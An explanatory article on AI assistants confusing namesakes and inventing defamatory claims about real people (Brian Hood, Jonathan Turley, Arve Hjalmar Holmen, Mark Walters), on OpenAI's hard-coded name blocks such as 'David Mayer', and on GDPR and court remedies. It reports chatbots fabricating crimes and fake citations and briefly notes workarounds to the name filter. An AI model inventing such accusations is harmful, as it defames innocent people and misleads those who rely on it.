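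When GPT-3.5 gave none of the answers, it often pointed out that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant. This counted as a wrong answer but would not have defamed anyone. The largest Qwen1.5 model scored even lower, at 28.2 percent, and often gave one person's answer as if there were no others, which is much closer to a substitution. Measuring how often a model conflates people therefore requires examining its wrong answers as well as its score.

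### Results from newer models

All the models in these experiments are now old, so their error rates should not be applied to the assistants people use in late 2026. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no measurement of how often current models merge people with the same name or substitute one for another, though one may exist, and the companies may have unpublished figures. The search did find newer papers that test related abilities, with mixed results.

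The test closest to AmbigBio uses similar people with different names. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two scientists equally well, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families which scientist matched, with web search turned off. When the question supplied only the two names as choices, the error rate ranged from 2.50 to 37.23 percent, depending on the model and its settings.

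The model made many of these errors even though it answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association from training can outweigh a detail in the question. In their example, a question describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and the model still chooses Einstein over Enrico Fermi because it associates relativity with him so strongly. The test did not include shared names, but if the same thing happens with namesakes, an assistant could correctly answer that the actor lives nowhere near Duluth and still attribute her tax conviction to the landlord.

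*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) does include shared names, but it mostly measures something other than name confusion. Its questions require several steps, such as finding which actors from the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award, when more than one film has that title. GPT-5 gave exactly the right set of answers to 13 percent of the questions with ambiguous names and 21 percent of the others. The questions were clearly hard for other reasons too, and an incomplete list of actors counts as a failure even if the model never confused two films.

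Models seem to do much better when their only task is to decide whether two entries describe the same thing. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents a database of facts drawn from a language model. When the system combined entries with the same name, it was right 98 percent of the time. The researchers also examined 100 pairs of same-name entries that the system had kept apart, and every pair described two different things. But many such decisions are easy. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* gives the constellation Taurus as an example of a correct match. Its example of a wrong match is two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga, one the mother of a duke of Urbino and the other an empress who lived a century later.

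Two Claude models had more trouble with harder pairs in *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers. The study gave them 372 pairs of author names with the same surname and first initial, along with paper titles, journals and shared co-authors, and asked whether each pair was one person. The models gave the same answer for only 42 percent of the pairs, and most of those answers were that they were unsure. A person then checked seven matches by hand. Six were correct, but the seventh combined Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two researchers who had worked with some of the same people.

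As with Google's mistake about Ashley MacIsaac, the first names should have ruled out the match. The Claude models had both first names in the prompt, so missing information cannot explain the error. But seven pairs, with one wrong match, are far too few to give an error rate, and the study chose these pairs because they were difficult.

### People without a Wikipedia article

The main limitation of the AmbigBio, ShadowLink, AmbigDocs and WhoQA tests is that they draw their subjects from Wikipedia. Even the less famous person in each AmbigBio pair was notable enough for an article. Jeffery Battle, the hairdresser Harold Newstead and most other people who might lose a job or a flat because of a namesake would not have been in AmbigBio.

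In the example of the two Lorna Tavishes, if only the actor has a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supports none of the four true claims about the bookkeeper. It still supports the two claims about tax evasion, which are false about her. Both FActScore and D-FActScore therefore come to 2 ÷ 6, or 33 percent. Because the scores are equal, comparing them doesn't reveal the merged record as intended.

Models also have more trouble telling which pages are about a private person. The passages in AmbigBio had clear titles, some of which gave the subject's occupation in brackets. A local news item about a court case has no such label, and it may not include any detail that a reader could check against what they know about the bookkeeper. Chiang and Lee expected models to find namesakes harder to separate on the open web than on Wikipedia.

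Models probably remember very little about most private people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 recent models about thousands of people and things, and counted how many models could state a specific, correct fact about each. On average, only about one model in eight recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, while 40 percent recognised a working researcher. Presumably, almost none would recognise a bookkeeper whom the press has mentioned once.

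When the models did not recognise a medallist, they usually answered "unknown", as an assistant should when asked about the bookkeeper. But the prompt told them to give that answer if they did not recognise the person, and it included the person's role, field and employer to prevent confusion with namesakes. A landlord who types only a name provides neither that instruction nor those details. Li and Shi also scored a biography of the wrong person as zero, the same as a refusal, so their scores do not show how often the models described somebody else.

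Testing assistants on private people would require a reliable record of each person to check the answers against. Chiang and Lee considered how this might work for a doctoral student with no Wikipedia article, whose details are spread across a LinkedIn profile and several lists of academic papers. Before scoring an answer, the software would have to work out which of those pages were about the student rather than someone with the same name. It could look for a page that connects the others, such as a personal website, but many private people have no such page.

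## Blocking a name instead of correcting the record: Brian Hood and ChatGPT

Someone who finds a false statement about themselves in an AI answer usually wants the company to correct it. In March 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained to OpenAI about a false statement ChatGPT had made about him. OpenAI responded in part with a *name block*, a filter that stops an assistant's answer whenever a listed name appears, even if it refers to someone else with that name.

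### A whistleblower described as an offender

In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the court case that followed lasted nearly a decade. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage, according to Wilding (2024), a comment from the University of Technology Sydney.

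Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him the chatbot had named him as a guilty party in the scandal. *A Victorian mayor is suing ChatGPT for defamation* (Burykin, 2023) reports that its output described him as having pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe a foreign official. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that ChatGPT described him as having been sentenced to 30 months in jail. The answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of which were "absolutely correct".

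ChatGPT had the right man and the right scandal but gave Hood the wrong role, so it had not confused him with a namesake. News reports about the case put his name close to words such as "bribery" and "guilty". A model that had learned those associations could easily attach the verdict to the man who exposed the crime, though this is a guess, since OpenAI has not explained what went wrong. A second identifier would not have prevented the error, because Hood's employer, country and dates all matched the real events. His case matters to people with namesakes because it led OpenAI to block his name, a remedy the company later applied to other names.

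### How the legal threat ended

On 21 March 2023 Hood sent OpenAI a formal letter of complaint. His lawyers gave the company 28 days to remove the statements or risk a defamation lawsuit, the Bay Post reported. Hood told The Courier that even working out which company to write to was difficult. OpenAI ignored the letter at first, then replied after several reminders in what he called a "pretty aggressive, non-cooperative way", relying on a notice on its website that ChatGPT was not fully accurate.

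By February 2024 Hood had given up the case, mainly because he expected it to cost tens of thousands of dollars. He was also no longer likely to win much. OpenAI had changed the newer version of ChatGPT so that it described his role correctly, and had made the older version return an error message when someone asked about his past. Both changes limited the harm to his reputation, and so the damages a court might award. Wilding adds that Hood would have struggled to prove that enough people had read the false answer to justify substantial damages. Far more people had probably learned that he was innocent from news coverage of his complaint than had ever read the false answer.

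Later accounts make the dispute sound more formal than it probably was. Business Day wrote in 2026 that Hood had "launched a defamation lawsuit", and a journalist from the technology site Ars Technica has referred to a "settlement" in April 2023. Hood describes a letter, an unhelpful reply and a decision not to take the matter further. He knows what happened better than anyone outside OpenAI, although a confidential settlement could have limited what he could say.

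### How the block works

Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that the block was a hard-coded filter, meaning a fixed rule that programmers had added to ChatGPT. It works on the finished text and leaves the language model as it was:

1. The model writes its answer in the usual way.
2. A separate program compares the text with a list of names.
3. If a listed name appears, the program cuts off the answer and the user sees an error message, such as "I'm unable to produce a response".

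The filter checks only for the name. "Brian Hood took bribes" and "Brian Hood exposed the bribery" both trigger it, and so would a sentence about a plumber with the same name.

A reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed the block about a month after Hood's threat became public. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, the block was still there a year and a half later, when users also found a few other blocked names. This seems to conflict with Hood's statement that the newer version described him correctly. OpenAI may have blocked his name in one version first and extended the filter afterwards. It may have since removed the block.

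### Why a model has no entry to correct

A company can correct a database record in seconds. If Brian Hood's record lists his role in the scandal as "offender", a clerk can change it to "whistleblower", and every later search will return the new word.

Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, points out that a language model has no editable record about each person. The sentence about Hood's 30 months in jail probably did not exist anywhere until ChatGPT wrote it. The internal numbers that produced it also help produce sentences about other mayors, bribes and banks, so changing them to fix one answer can affect unrelated ones. The model could have made the mistake from accurate articles, so there may have been no false source to delete.

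A correction is also hard to verify, because a model's wording is usually partly random and the same question can get different answers. Suppose a change reduces the false claim about Hood from one in five answers to one in 200. If he asked 20 times to check, he would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no error. But if 10,000 people each asked once, about 50 would still read that he went to prison.

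OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe, as Christakis quoted it in 2024, let people ask for a correction but warned that the company might not be able to make one "in every instance". If it couldn't, they could ask the company to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's output.

### Retraining, editing, sources and filters

A company that wants to stop a false answer can intervene before, during or after the model's work.

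| Remedy | What the company changes | Likely result for a question about Hood |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The training text, then all of the model's numbers | Perhaps a correct answer, after a long wait |
| Editing | Some of the model's numbers | A correct answer to some wordings of the question |
| Supplying sources | The text that the model receives with the question | A correct answer, if the pages are good and the model reads them properly |
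| Filtering output | The answer that reaches the user | No answer, if the filter blocks his name |

Retraining is the most thorough of these remedies and the most expensive. France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, suggests that companies retrain periodically, handling many people's requests at once, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Christakis objects that continual retraining would be expensive and harm the environment, and might still fail because errors are a matter of probability. Hood's case supports him, since a model retrained on the same accurate articles could make the same mistake.

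Editing a model is cheaper than retraining it from scratch. The company can adjust selected numbers in the model directly, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it briefly on examples of the answers it should give. But nobody can write out every question that might produce the false claim. A model that correctly answers "Who is Brian Hood?" might still name him when someone asks who went to prison over the banknote bribes.

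Giving ChatGPT sources to consult avoids the problem of changing the model itself. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, found that ChatGPT falsely described him as a child murderer. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, the false answer stopped after OpenAI made ChatGPT search the web when asked who someone is. Web search also suits Hood's case, because many reliable articles explain what he did. It is riskier for someone with a famous namesake, since the search may return accurate pages about the wrong person.

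A filter could be more selective than a block on a whole name. Google has described a classifier that would estimate whether a question is likely to name a private person, so that the system could decline to answer. Christakis hopes that filters will eventually be able to remove only the inaccurate part of an answer about a public figure. This would be difficult because a rule against any sentence that links Hood's name with a conviction would also delete "Brian Hood was never convicted of anything". The filter would have to interpret each sentence, and it could also misinterpret them.

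### The accuracy principle in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand corrections to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, without suing for defamation. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep this data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Articles 16 and 17 give individuals matching rights to correction and erasure, as CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) sets out.

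A person can take a complaint to a public regulator, which can order changes and impose a fine. The accuracy principle doesn't depend on publication, so a complaint could succeed even if nobody else had seen the false answer. Hood would have avoided the two obstacles that troubled him most, the expense of a trial and the need to prove who had read the answer.

Regulators disagree about how the principle applies to a language model. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a model contains no personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships. On that view, people cannot demand that the model itself be corrected, but their rights apply to the output of a product such as ChatGPT. Critics replied that if a model can reliably produce Donald Trump's birth date, it must contain the date in some form. Christakis reports that the CNIL seems to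 favour deciding case by case.

If the law covers only a model's outputs, a company that reliably blocks a false statement has arguably dealt with it. If the law also covers the model itself, a block can't be enough, because the company still holds the inaccurate data.

OpenAI might also argue that a step nobody knows how to take isn't "reasonable", and so it had done all the law required. But a taskforce of European regulators rejected the broader excuse in its report on ChatGPT: "Technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" (EDPB, 2024). It reasoned that companies have to consider data protection when they design a system. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the report as finding OpenAI's transparency measures useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The report gave the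 taskforce's view of the law and did not rule against OpenAI.

In 2024 the UK's regulator proposed a more flexible test, under which the accuracy required depends on what the system is for. A tool that helps game designers invent plots may produce false statements about real people, but one that summarises customer complaints must be accurate. A general-purpose chatbot does both kinds of work, but someone who asks it "Who is Brian Hood?" plainly wants facts.

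### A wrong birth date

noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian regulator in April 2024. The complainant was an unnamed public figure, and Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date when asked for his birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it had no way to do so. The complaint also accused the company of failing to disclose what data it held about him and where it came from.

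According to the complaint, which Christakis quotes, OpenAI said it could prevent the error only by blocking all information about Schrems. It declined to do that because he was a public figure and the public had a right to information about him.

A wrong birthday is a good test of the principle because it harms a person much less than a false claim of a criminal conviction. Blocking everything about Schrems would have been out of proportion to the error, so OpenAI had reason to refuse. But it had no smaller remedy to offer, and the wrong date stayed. OpenAI's argument about public figures also applies to Hood, an elected mayor, yet it had blocked his name a year earlier. Perhaps it did so because the accusation was more serious, or because of the threat of a lawsuit.

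### A man accused of killing his sons

The second complaint concerned Holmen, who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. He asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer, which noyb (2025) reproduces in the complaint, said two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It described Holmen as their father and said a court had sentenced him to 21 years for murdering them and attempting to murder his third son.

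Trondheim really is Holmen's home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. The mix of true and false details resembles a merged record and would have a similar effect on a reader, but noyb treats the story as an invention and doesn't identify a namesake or a real crime behind it.

He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model, and suggested a fine. Deleting the saved conversation should be simple, but fine-tuning is a much larger request, and noyb doubts that anything short of retraining the whole model could guarantee the story's removal. noyb accepts that web search has stopped the false answer, but argues that the GDPR applies to data inside the system, not only to what users see.

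Neither complaint had produced a decision by late 2026. The Schrems complaint reached the complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending more than two years after filing. The Irish regulator had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025, and noyb listed that as pending too.

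Ireland became involved because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Dublin, and one national regulator normally leads on cross-border complaints. noyb had argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and that OpenAI made the real decisions in San Francisco, so the Norwegian regulator should act itself. A complaint to a regulator may cost a private person far less than a lawsuit, but these two complaints have not moved quickly.

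### Blocking for a month and blocking for good

A name block is a sensible emergency measure. A company can add a name to a list long before it can retrain a model, and the filter then stops every answer in that product that contains the name, however the model words it. When an assistant is telling people that a man murdered his children, reliably stopping that claim matters more than anything else the assistant might say about him. noyb asked for something comparable in Holmen's case, a temporary restriction on the use of his data while the regulator investigated. If few strangers have reason to look up a private person, the public loses almost nothing when that person's name is blocked for a short time.

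The drawbacks of blocking a name grow with time, and they are greater for someone in public life. Voters in Hepburn Shire could reasonably want to ask about their mayor, and the true answer was to his credit. A block withholds that answer along with the false one. Like deleting the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac, it also does nothing to correct what earlier readers were told. A constituent who asks again and gets an error message may suspect that Hood has something to hide.

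Blocking a name in one part of a service may also leave false claims in another. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. According to Business Day, Meta eventually removed all information about him from the chatbot's text answers, but its voice feature then produced new false claims. Meta later apologised and the two sides resolved the dispute.

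Techdirt argues that hard-coded blocks are "hardly sustainable, scalable" or sensible, and mainly let companies get rid of people who threaten to sue. It also argues that users should be responsible if they publish an AI answer without checking it. That would not protect someone like the bookkeeper Lorna Tavish, whose landlord might reject her after reading a false answer and never publish anything. But Techdirt's point about who gets a block is fair. Even with lawyers and international press attention, Hood waited weeks for a reply.

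The CNIL allows companies to filter outputs when retraining would be disproportionate, but it would rather they use general rules against producing personal data than a simple blacklist. A general rule could at least protect people who have never complained. If a company uses a list, it needs to review each name, test whether the model still makes the original mistake, and lift the block once a better remedy works. By early 2024, according to Hood, the newer ChatGPT could describe him correctly, but that December ChatGPT was still cutting off answers that contained his name.

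## Blocked names and the people who share them: David Mayer and others

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". Until then, few people outside OpenAI knew that it blocked certain names. Many people are called David Mayer, and nobody could work out which of them the block was for.

### How users found the list

When users asked "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT began to answer, then deleted its text and showed an error. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing the name anywhere in a message, even mid-conversation, ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the same error.

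Five threads about the name appeared on Reddit's conspiracy forum, where many users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt the connection. ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", and he told the Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed.

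Users then tried other names, and by 3 December they had found six blocked names in all. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists them as David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Some of the blocks were much older than the publicity, and Zittrain's students at Harvard had pointed out his at least a year earlier.

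Willison adds that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send text to its models, handled all six names normally. This counts against a theory in the forum discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?*, which compared the problem to "glitch tokens", odd fragments of text that make a language model malfunction. If the model had been unable to handle "David Mayer", the API should have had trouble too.

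It also means that the block protected people in only one place. A recruitment firm that had built its own software on the API could still have received a false accusation against Hood.

### What is known about each name

Zittrain, a law professor who studies the internet, got the fullest explanation by asking people he knew at OpenAI, which supports a library project he directs. In an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), he reports that they said ChatGPT treated only a "tiny number" of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT persistently made things up about the person. The company had apparently spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and added his after seeing what ChatGPT invented about him, although he had never complained.

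Before that explanation appeared, people had made two plausible but wrong guesses about why Zittrain's name was blocked. One was that he had used the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove some links about them, because he had lectured on it. The other was that the block was connected to the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cited work by both him and Turley. 404 Media tested the second guess by entering the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and none of them caused an error.

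In *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023), Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, describes an answer that reported a sexual harassment claim against him. The claim supposedly arose from a trip he never took, while he taught at a university where he had never worked. The answer cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. ChatGPT had invented the claim, not confused him with someone of the same name. He didn't sue, and OpenAI never contacted him. The invented claim is very probably why his name was on the list, since it fits one of the two reasons OpenAI gave Zittrain, but the company has not confirmed this.

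Scorza's name was probably blocked because of a privacy request. He is an Italian lawyer, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) names him as a member of the board of Italy's data-protection authority. In 2023 he wrote publicly about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt reasonably infers that OpenAI dealt with the request by blocking his name.

Nobody has published evidence of why the name of Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, was blocked. Techdirt suggests another European privacy request. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, thinks the people on the list have in common that ChatGPT had told false stories about them. That would include Faber, but Turley gives no example involving him.

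Hood's case is clearer, since he had threatened to sue. But Zittrain's name was blocked even though he had no dispute with OpenAI. A dispute apparently did not guarantee a block either, since Mark Walters, a radio host who sued the company for defamation, was not among the six names that users found.

### The historian and the militant's alias

OpenAI first responded to questions about David Mayer with a general statement that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI later said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". The company removed the block within days of its discovery, but did not say what the tool was, why it had flagged the name, or which David Mayer, if any, the flag was meant for.

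Many people suspected that the block concerned an American army veteran and theatre historian at the University of Manchester, because his name had already caused him serious trouble. At 90, he had endured three years of travel delays and lost mail. According to a summary from the Counter Extremism Project, he searched online to find out why he was "a denied party" and discovered that Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant wanted by Russia for terrorist attacks, had once used "David Mayer" as an alias.

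Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, reprinted from the *New York Times*, adds that David Mayer's financial transactions were frozen and important academic letters did not get through. His family said the problems continued until he died in 2023, aged 94.

This looks like the same name-only matching that TransUnion used, except that David Mayer was only an alias of the wanted man. A militant can take anyone's name as an alias, so an unusual name is no protection. Almost any second identifier would have distinguished the two men. Chatayev was born in Russia and was believed to be missing his right arm and left leg.

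It is unknown whether the historian had anything to do with ChatGPT's block. Techdirt calls him a "likely culprit", and The Wall Street Journal notes that he could in theory have made a privacy request. OpenAI would not say whether there was a connection, and none of these accounts reports that he or his family had contacted the company. The only evidence for a connection is the shared name and a well-known story about it. The historian was also confused with Chatayev because of a shared name.

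If ChatGPT blocked the name because of somebody else, the historian's name caused him another problem, this time after his death. ChatGPT could not describe his research. It also could not have told a worried colleague or bank clerk that a militant had used his name, because that answer would have contained "David Mayer".

After OpenAI removed the block, *Entrepreneur* asked ChatGPT about David Mayer. ChatGPT answered that the name "could refer to several individuals" and asked which field the person worked in. This disambiguation served every David Mayer better than the error message had. The *New York Times* found that ChatGPT could now identify Mayer as a professor but still couldn't provide information about his trouble with the alias.

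### What the other David Mayers lose

If 200 people share a name and one of them asks OpenAI for protection, only 0.5 percent of the people affected by a block on that name have asked for it. The other 199 get the error message without having asked for anything. If the request came from one of Denmark's 2,816 men with the first name Jens and the surname Jensen, the share would be about 0.04 percent. For a name that only two people have, it would be half. OpenAI said the block on "David Mayer" was a mistake, so it may be that nobody with that name had asked for protection.

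These percentages are based on the number of people, and it could be fairer to base them on the number of questions. Most questions that contain "Jonathan Turley" are presumably about the law professor, so in most conversations the block probably applied to the man it was meant for, even if dozens of others share his name.

If we count the questions it affects, a block looks much worse when an obscure person requests it. If Lorna Tavish the bookkeeper asked OpenAI to block her name, nearly all the lost answers would be about the film actor. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. It declined to block Max Schrems's name because the public had a right to information about him, and the same reasoning would apply to the actor. A private person with a famous namesake is therefore unlikely to get a block, although she is among the people most likely to need protection from conflation.

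People who share a blocked name also enter it into ChatGPT far more often than strangers do. One user set his name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the program would not acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. Ordinary tasks that used the name would have gone wrong in the same way.

A teacher might paste in a list of 28 pupils and ask ChatGPT to sort them into groups of four. If one pupil is called David Mayer, the answer stops when it reaches his name. The error message doesn't mention a name, so the teacher may blame the length of the list or the internet connection. If she suspects a name, she can find it by testing half the list, then half of whichever part fails, and so on. With 28 names this takes up to five tests, and she may have to start a new chat after each failure.

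If a jobseeker named David Mayer asks ChatGPT to improve his CV, the answer may stop at the first line, where his name appears. He can avoid the filter if he knows it exists. Zittrain notes that ChatGPT worked normally when it included his own middle initial or was told to write "banana" instead of his name. But the jobseeker can't control what an employer does with his CV. An employer who asks ChatGPT to compare thirty applicants could get an error until she removes his file, and she might not bother to read it separately.

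The third case is a page that happens to mention the name. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a village newsletter in which David Mayer won the vegetable show. The response would fail only if it named him, so the same request might work one day and not the next. Similarly, when Zittrain asked who had founded his research centre, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out, then broke off when he pressed it. The first answer may have been more misleading because it gave no sign that anything was missing.

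Outsiders could also misuse such a filter to interrupt other people's work with ChatGPT.

### Filtering a false claim

OpenAI could have blocked only the accusation against Hood. TechSpot reports that the company agreed to filter out the false statements about him and then put a filter on his name, although Hood did not describe any such agreement.

A *claim filter* would stop an answer only if it contained both a listed name and a specific false claim. The simplest kind would look for certain words near the name. Suppose Lorna Tavish the bookkeeper has complained that ChatGPT attributed the actor's conviction for tax evasion to her. OpenAI could block every answer that contains her name, or only answers that combine it with "tax evasion" or "evaded tax". The table shows how each filter would treat six sentences.

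| Sentence in the answer | Accurate? | Name filter | Claim filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorna Tavish is a bookkeeper in Duluth. | Yes | Stops it | Allows it |
| Lorna Tavish of Duluth evaded tax. | No | Stops it | Stops it |
| Lorna Tavish of Duluth hid her income from the government. | No | Stops it | Allows it |
| Lorna Tavish of Duluth robbed a bank. | No | Stops it | Allows it |
| The film actor Lorna Tavish evaded tax. | Yes | Stops it | Stops it |
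| The building firm's bookkeeper in Duluth evaded tax. | No | Allows it | Allows it |

The name filter stops three of the four false sentences, but it also stops both accurate ones. It misses the last false sentence because that sentence doesn't name her, although anyone who knows the firm would know who its bookkeeper is. Judging by what happened with Zittrain's name, the filter would also miss a false sentence that included her middle initial.

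The claim filter allows the harmless sentence about the bookkeeper's job but stops only one of the four false sentences, because it cannot recognise new accusations or reworded old ones. A second language model could check the meaning of each answer and would probably catch the sentence about hidden income, but this would cost more and could delay answers. Zittrain mentions speculation that ChatGPT already shows answers before its checks are complete because holding them back would be too slow. A claim filter on that system might act only after the user had read the accusation.

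The fifth sentence is the hardest for people with namesakes. A claim filter suits Hood because any answer about the banknote scandal that says he went to prison for bribery is false. The claim about tax evasion is true of Lorna Tavish the actor but false of Lorna Tavish the bookkeeper, so a filter that protects the bookkeeper also blocks accurate reporting about the actor.

Suppose ChatGPT writes 1,000 answers a month containing the name "Lorna Tavish". In 50 of them it falsely says that the bookkeeper evaded tax, and in 200 it correctly says that the actor did. The other 750 are accurate and don't mention tax. A name filter blocks all 50 false answers and all 950 accurate ones, or 19 accurate answers for each false one. If a claim filter recognises four-fifths of the wordings of the tax claim, it blocks 40 of the 50 false answers and 160 accurate answers about the actor, or four accurate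 answers for each false one.

Based on these invented figures, I would use the claim filter as the long-term remedy and keep the name filter for emergencies, when even ten false answers a month would be too many.

OpenAI could add a second identifier to the claim filter, so that it blocks the tax claim only when the answer also mentions Duluth or bookkeeping. This would allow most reports about the actor. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that names shared by several people need some way of being made unique.

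But this version would miss the answer "Lorna Tavish evaded tax", even if a landlord had asked about his tenant in Duluth. To catch that, the filter would have to check the question as well as the answer. OpenAI would also have to store the bookkeeper's town and occupation, which would be awkward if she had asked the company to hold less information about her.

OpenAI told Zittrain that "something more refined" was on its to-do list. It said it had added the existing filter as a patch in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular, and had left it largely unchanged.

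### Which blocks remain

In December 2024, after OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer, the other five names still produced errors. Turley wrongly wrote in a column that month that ChatGPT still would not name the historian David Mayer.

The latest published test found for any of the five is from 25 April 2025. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" and got the error message each time. The group treats this as political censorship because ChatGPT gave a long answer about Nina Jankowicz, a former government official who often disagrees with Turley about free speech. The test is good evidence that the block was still in place but poor evidence of a political motive. Turley wrote that he did not believe the block was retaliation, and the explanation OpenAI gave Zittrain accounts for it without a political motive.

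No comparable test from 2025 turned up for Hood, Zittrain, Faber or Scorza, and none from 2026 for any of the five names. OpenAI may have removed the blocks, replaced them with the better filter it mentioned, or left them in place.

There is also little evidence about other assistants. Turley wrote in December 2024 that only ChatGPT had blocked him. A commenter on his column said that Google's Gemini produced his biography without difficulty. This suggests that Google did not share OpenAI's list, but Google could have its own list of names that nobody has tried. Meta removed Robert Starbuck from its chatbot's text answers, which would have had much the same effect as a name block, though Meta may have used a different method.

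Users can discover such a list only by typing a name on it, and they are unlikely to test for people with common names and no public profile. Zittrain argues that companies should disclose how they intervene in their models' answers. His research centre already runs Lumen, a public database that records changes to Google's search results after legal demands over copyright and some other issues. Lumen does not yet cover privacy requests, because publishing the requester's name could defeat the purpose of the request.

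## Who is liable for a false AI summary: Walters v. OpenAI and the Munich ruling

Jeffery Battle's lawsuit went to arbitration, Ashley MacIsaac withdrew his, and Brian Hood never filed one, so none of these disputes led to a court ruling on whether a company is liable for what its AI writes about a person. Courts in Georgia and Munich have ruled on that question, with opposite results. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's lawsuit over a false accusation by ChatGPT. A year later, the Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers, which its AI Overviews had confused with dubious firms.

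### The embezzlement claim against Mark Walters

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After he tried several times to get a summary, ChatGPT told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either. The media-law blog Inforrm describes the allegation as entirely fabricated, so ChatGPT invented it rather than confusing Walters with someone else.

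Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show and calls himself the "loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). He sued OpenAI in June 2023. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025 without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. She gave three independent grounds for the ruling, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2025).

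The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The answer also contained contradictions and other signs of error. Riehl testified that he did not believe it at first, and within 90 minutes he confirmed that it was false.

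Cason also found that Walters could not prove fault. She classed him as a *limited-purpose public figure*, a public figure only for the controversies he takes part in, so he had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. But OpenAI could know that ChatGPT makes mistakes without knowing that a particular answer was false. Judge Adams's 2026 opinion in the Delaware case *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* quotes Cason's finding that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer Riehl received would probably be wrong.

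Walters would have lost even under the lower negligence standard, because he offered no testimony, documents or expert report showing what OpenAI had done carelessly. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, says the company was not negligent because it leads the industry in reducing such errors and warns users about those that remain. That argument would be weaker if the AI had confused two people. The claimant could point to a specific precaution, such as comparing the two people's towns, and ask an expert whether it would have prevented the mistake, which a company's good average record doesn't show.

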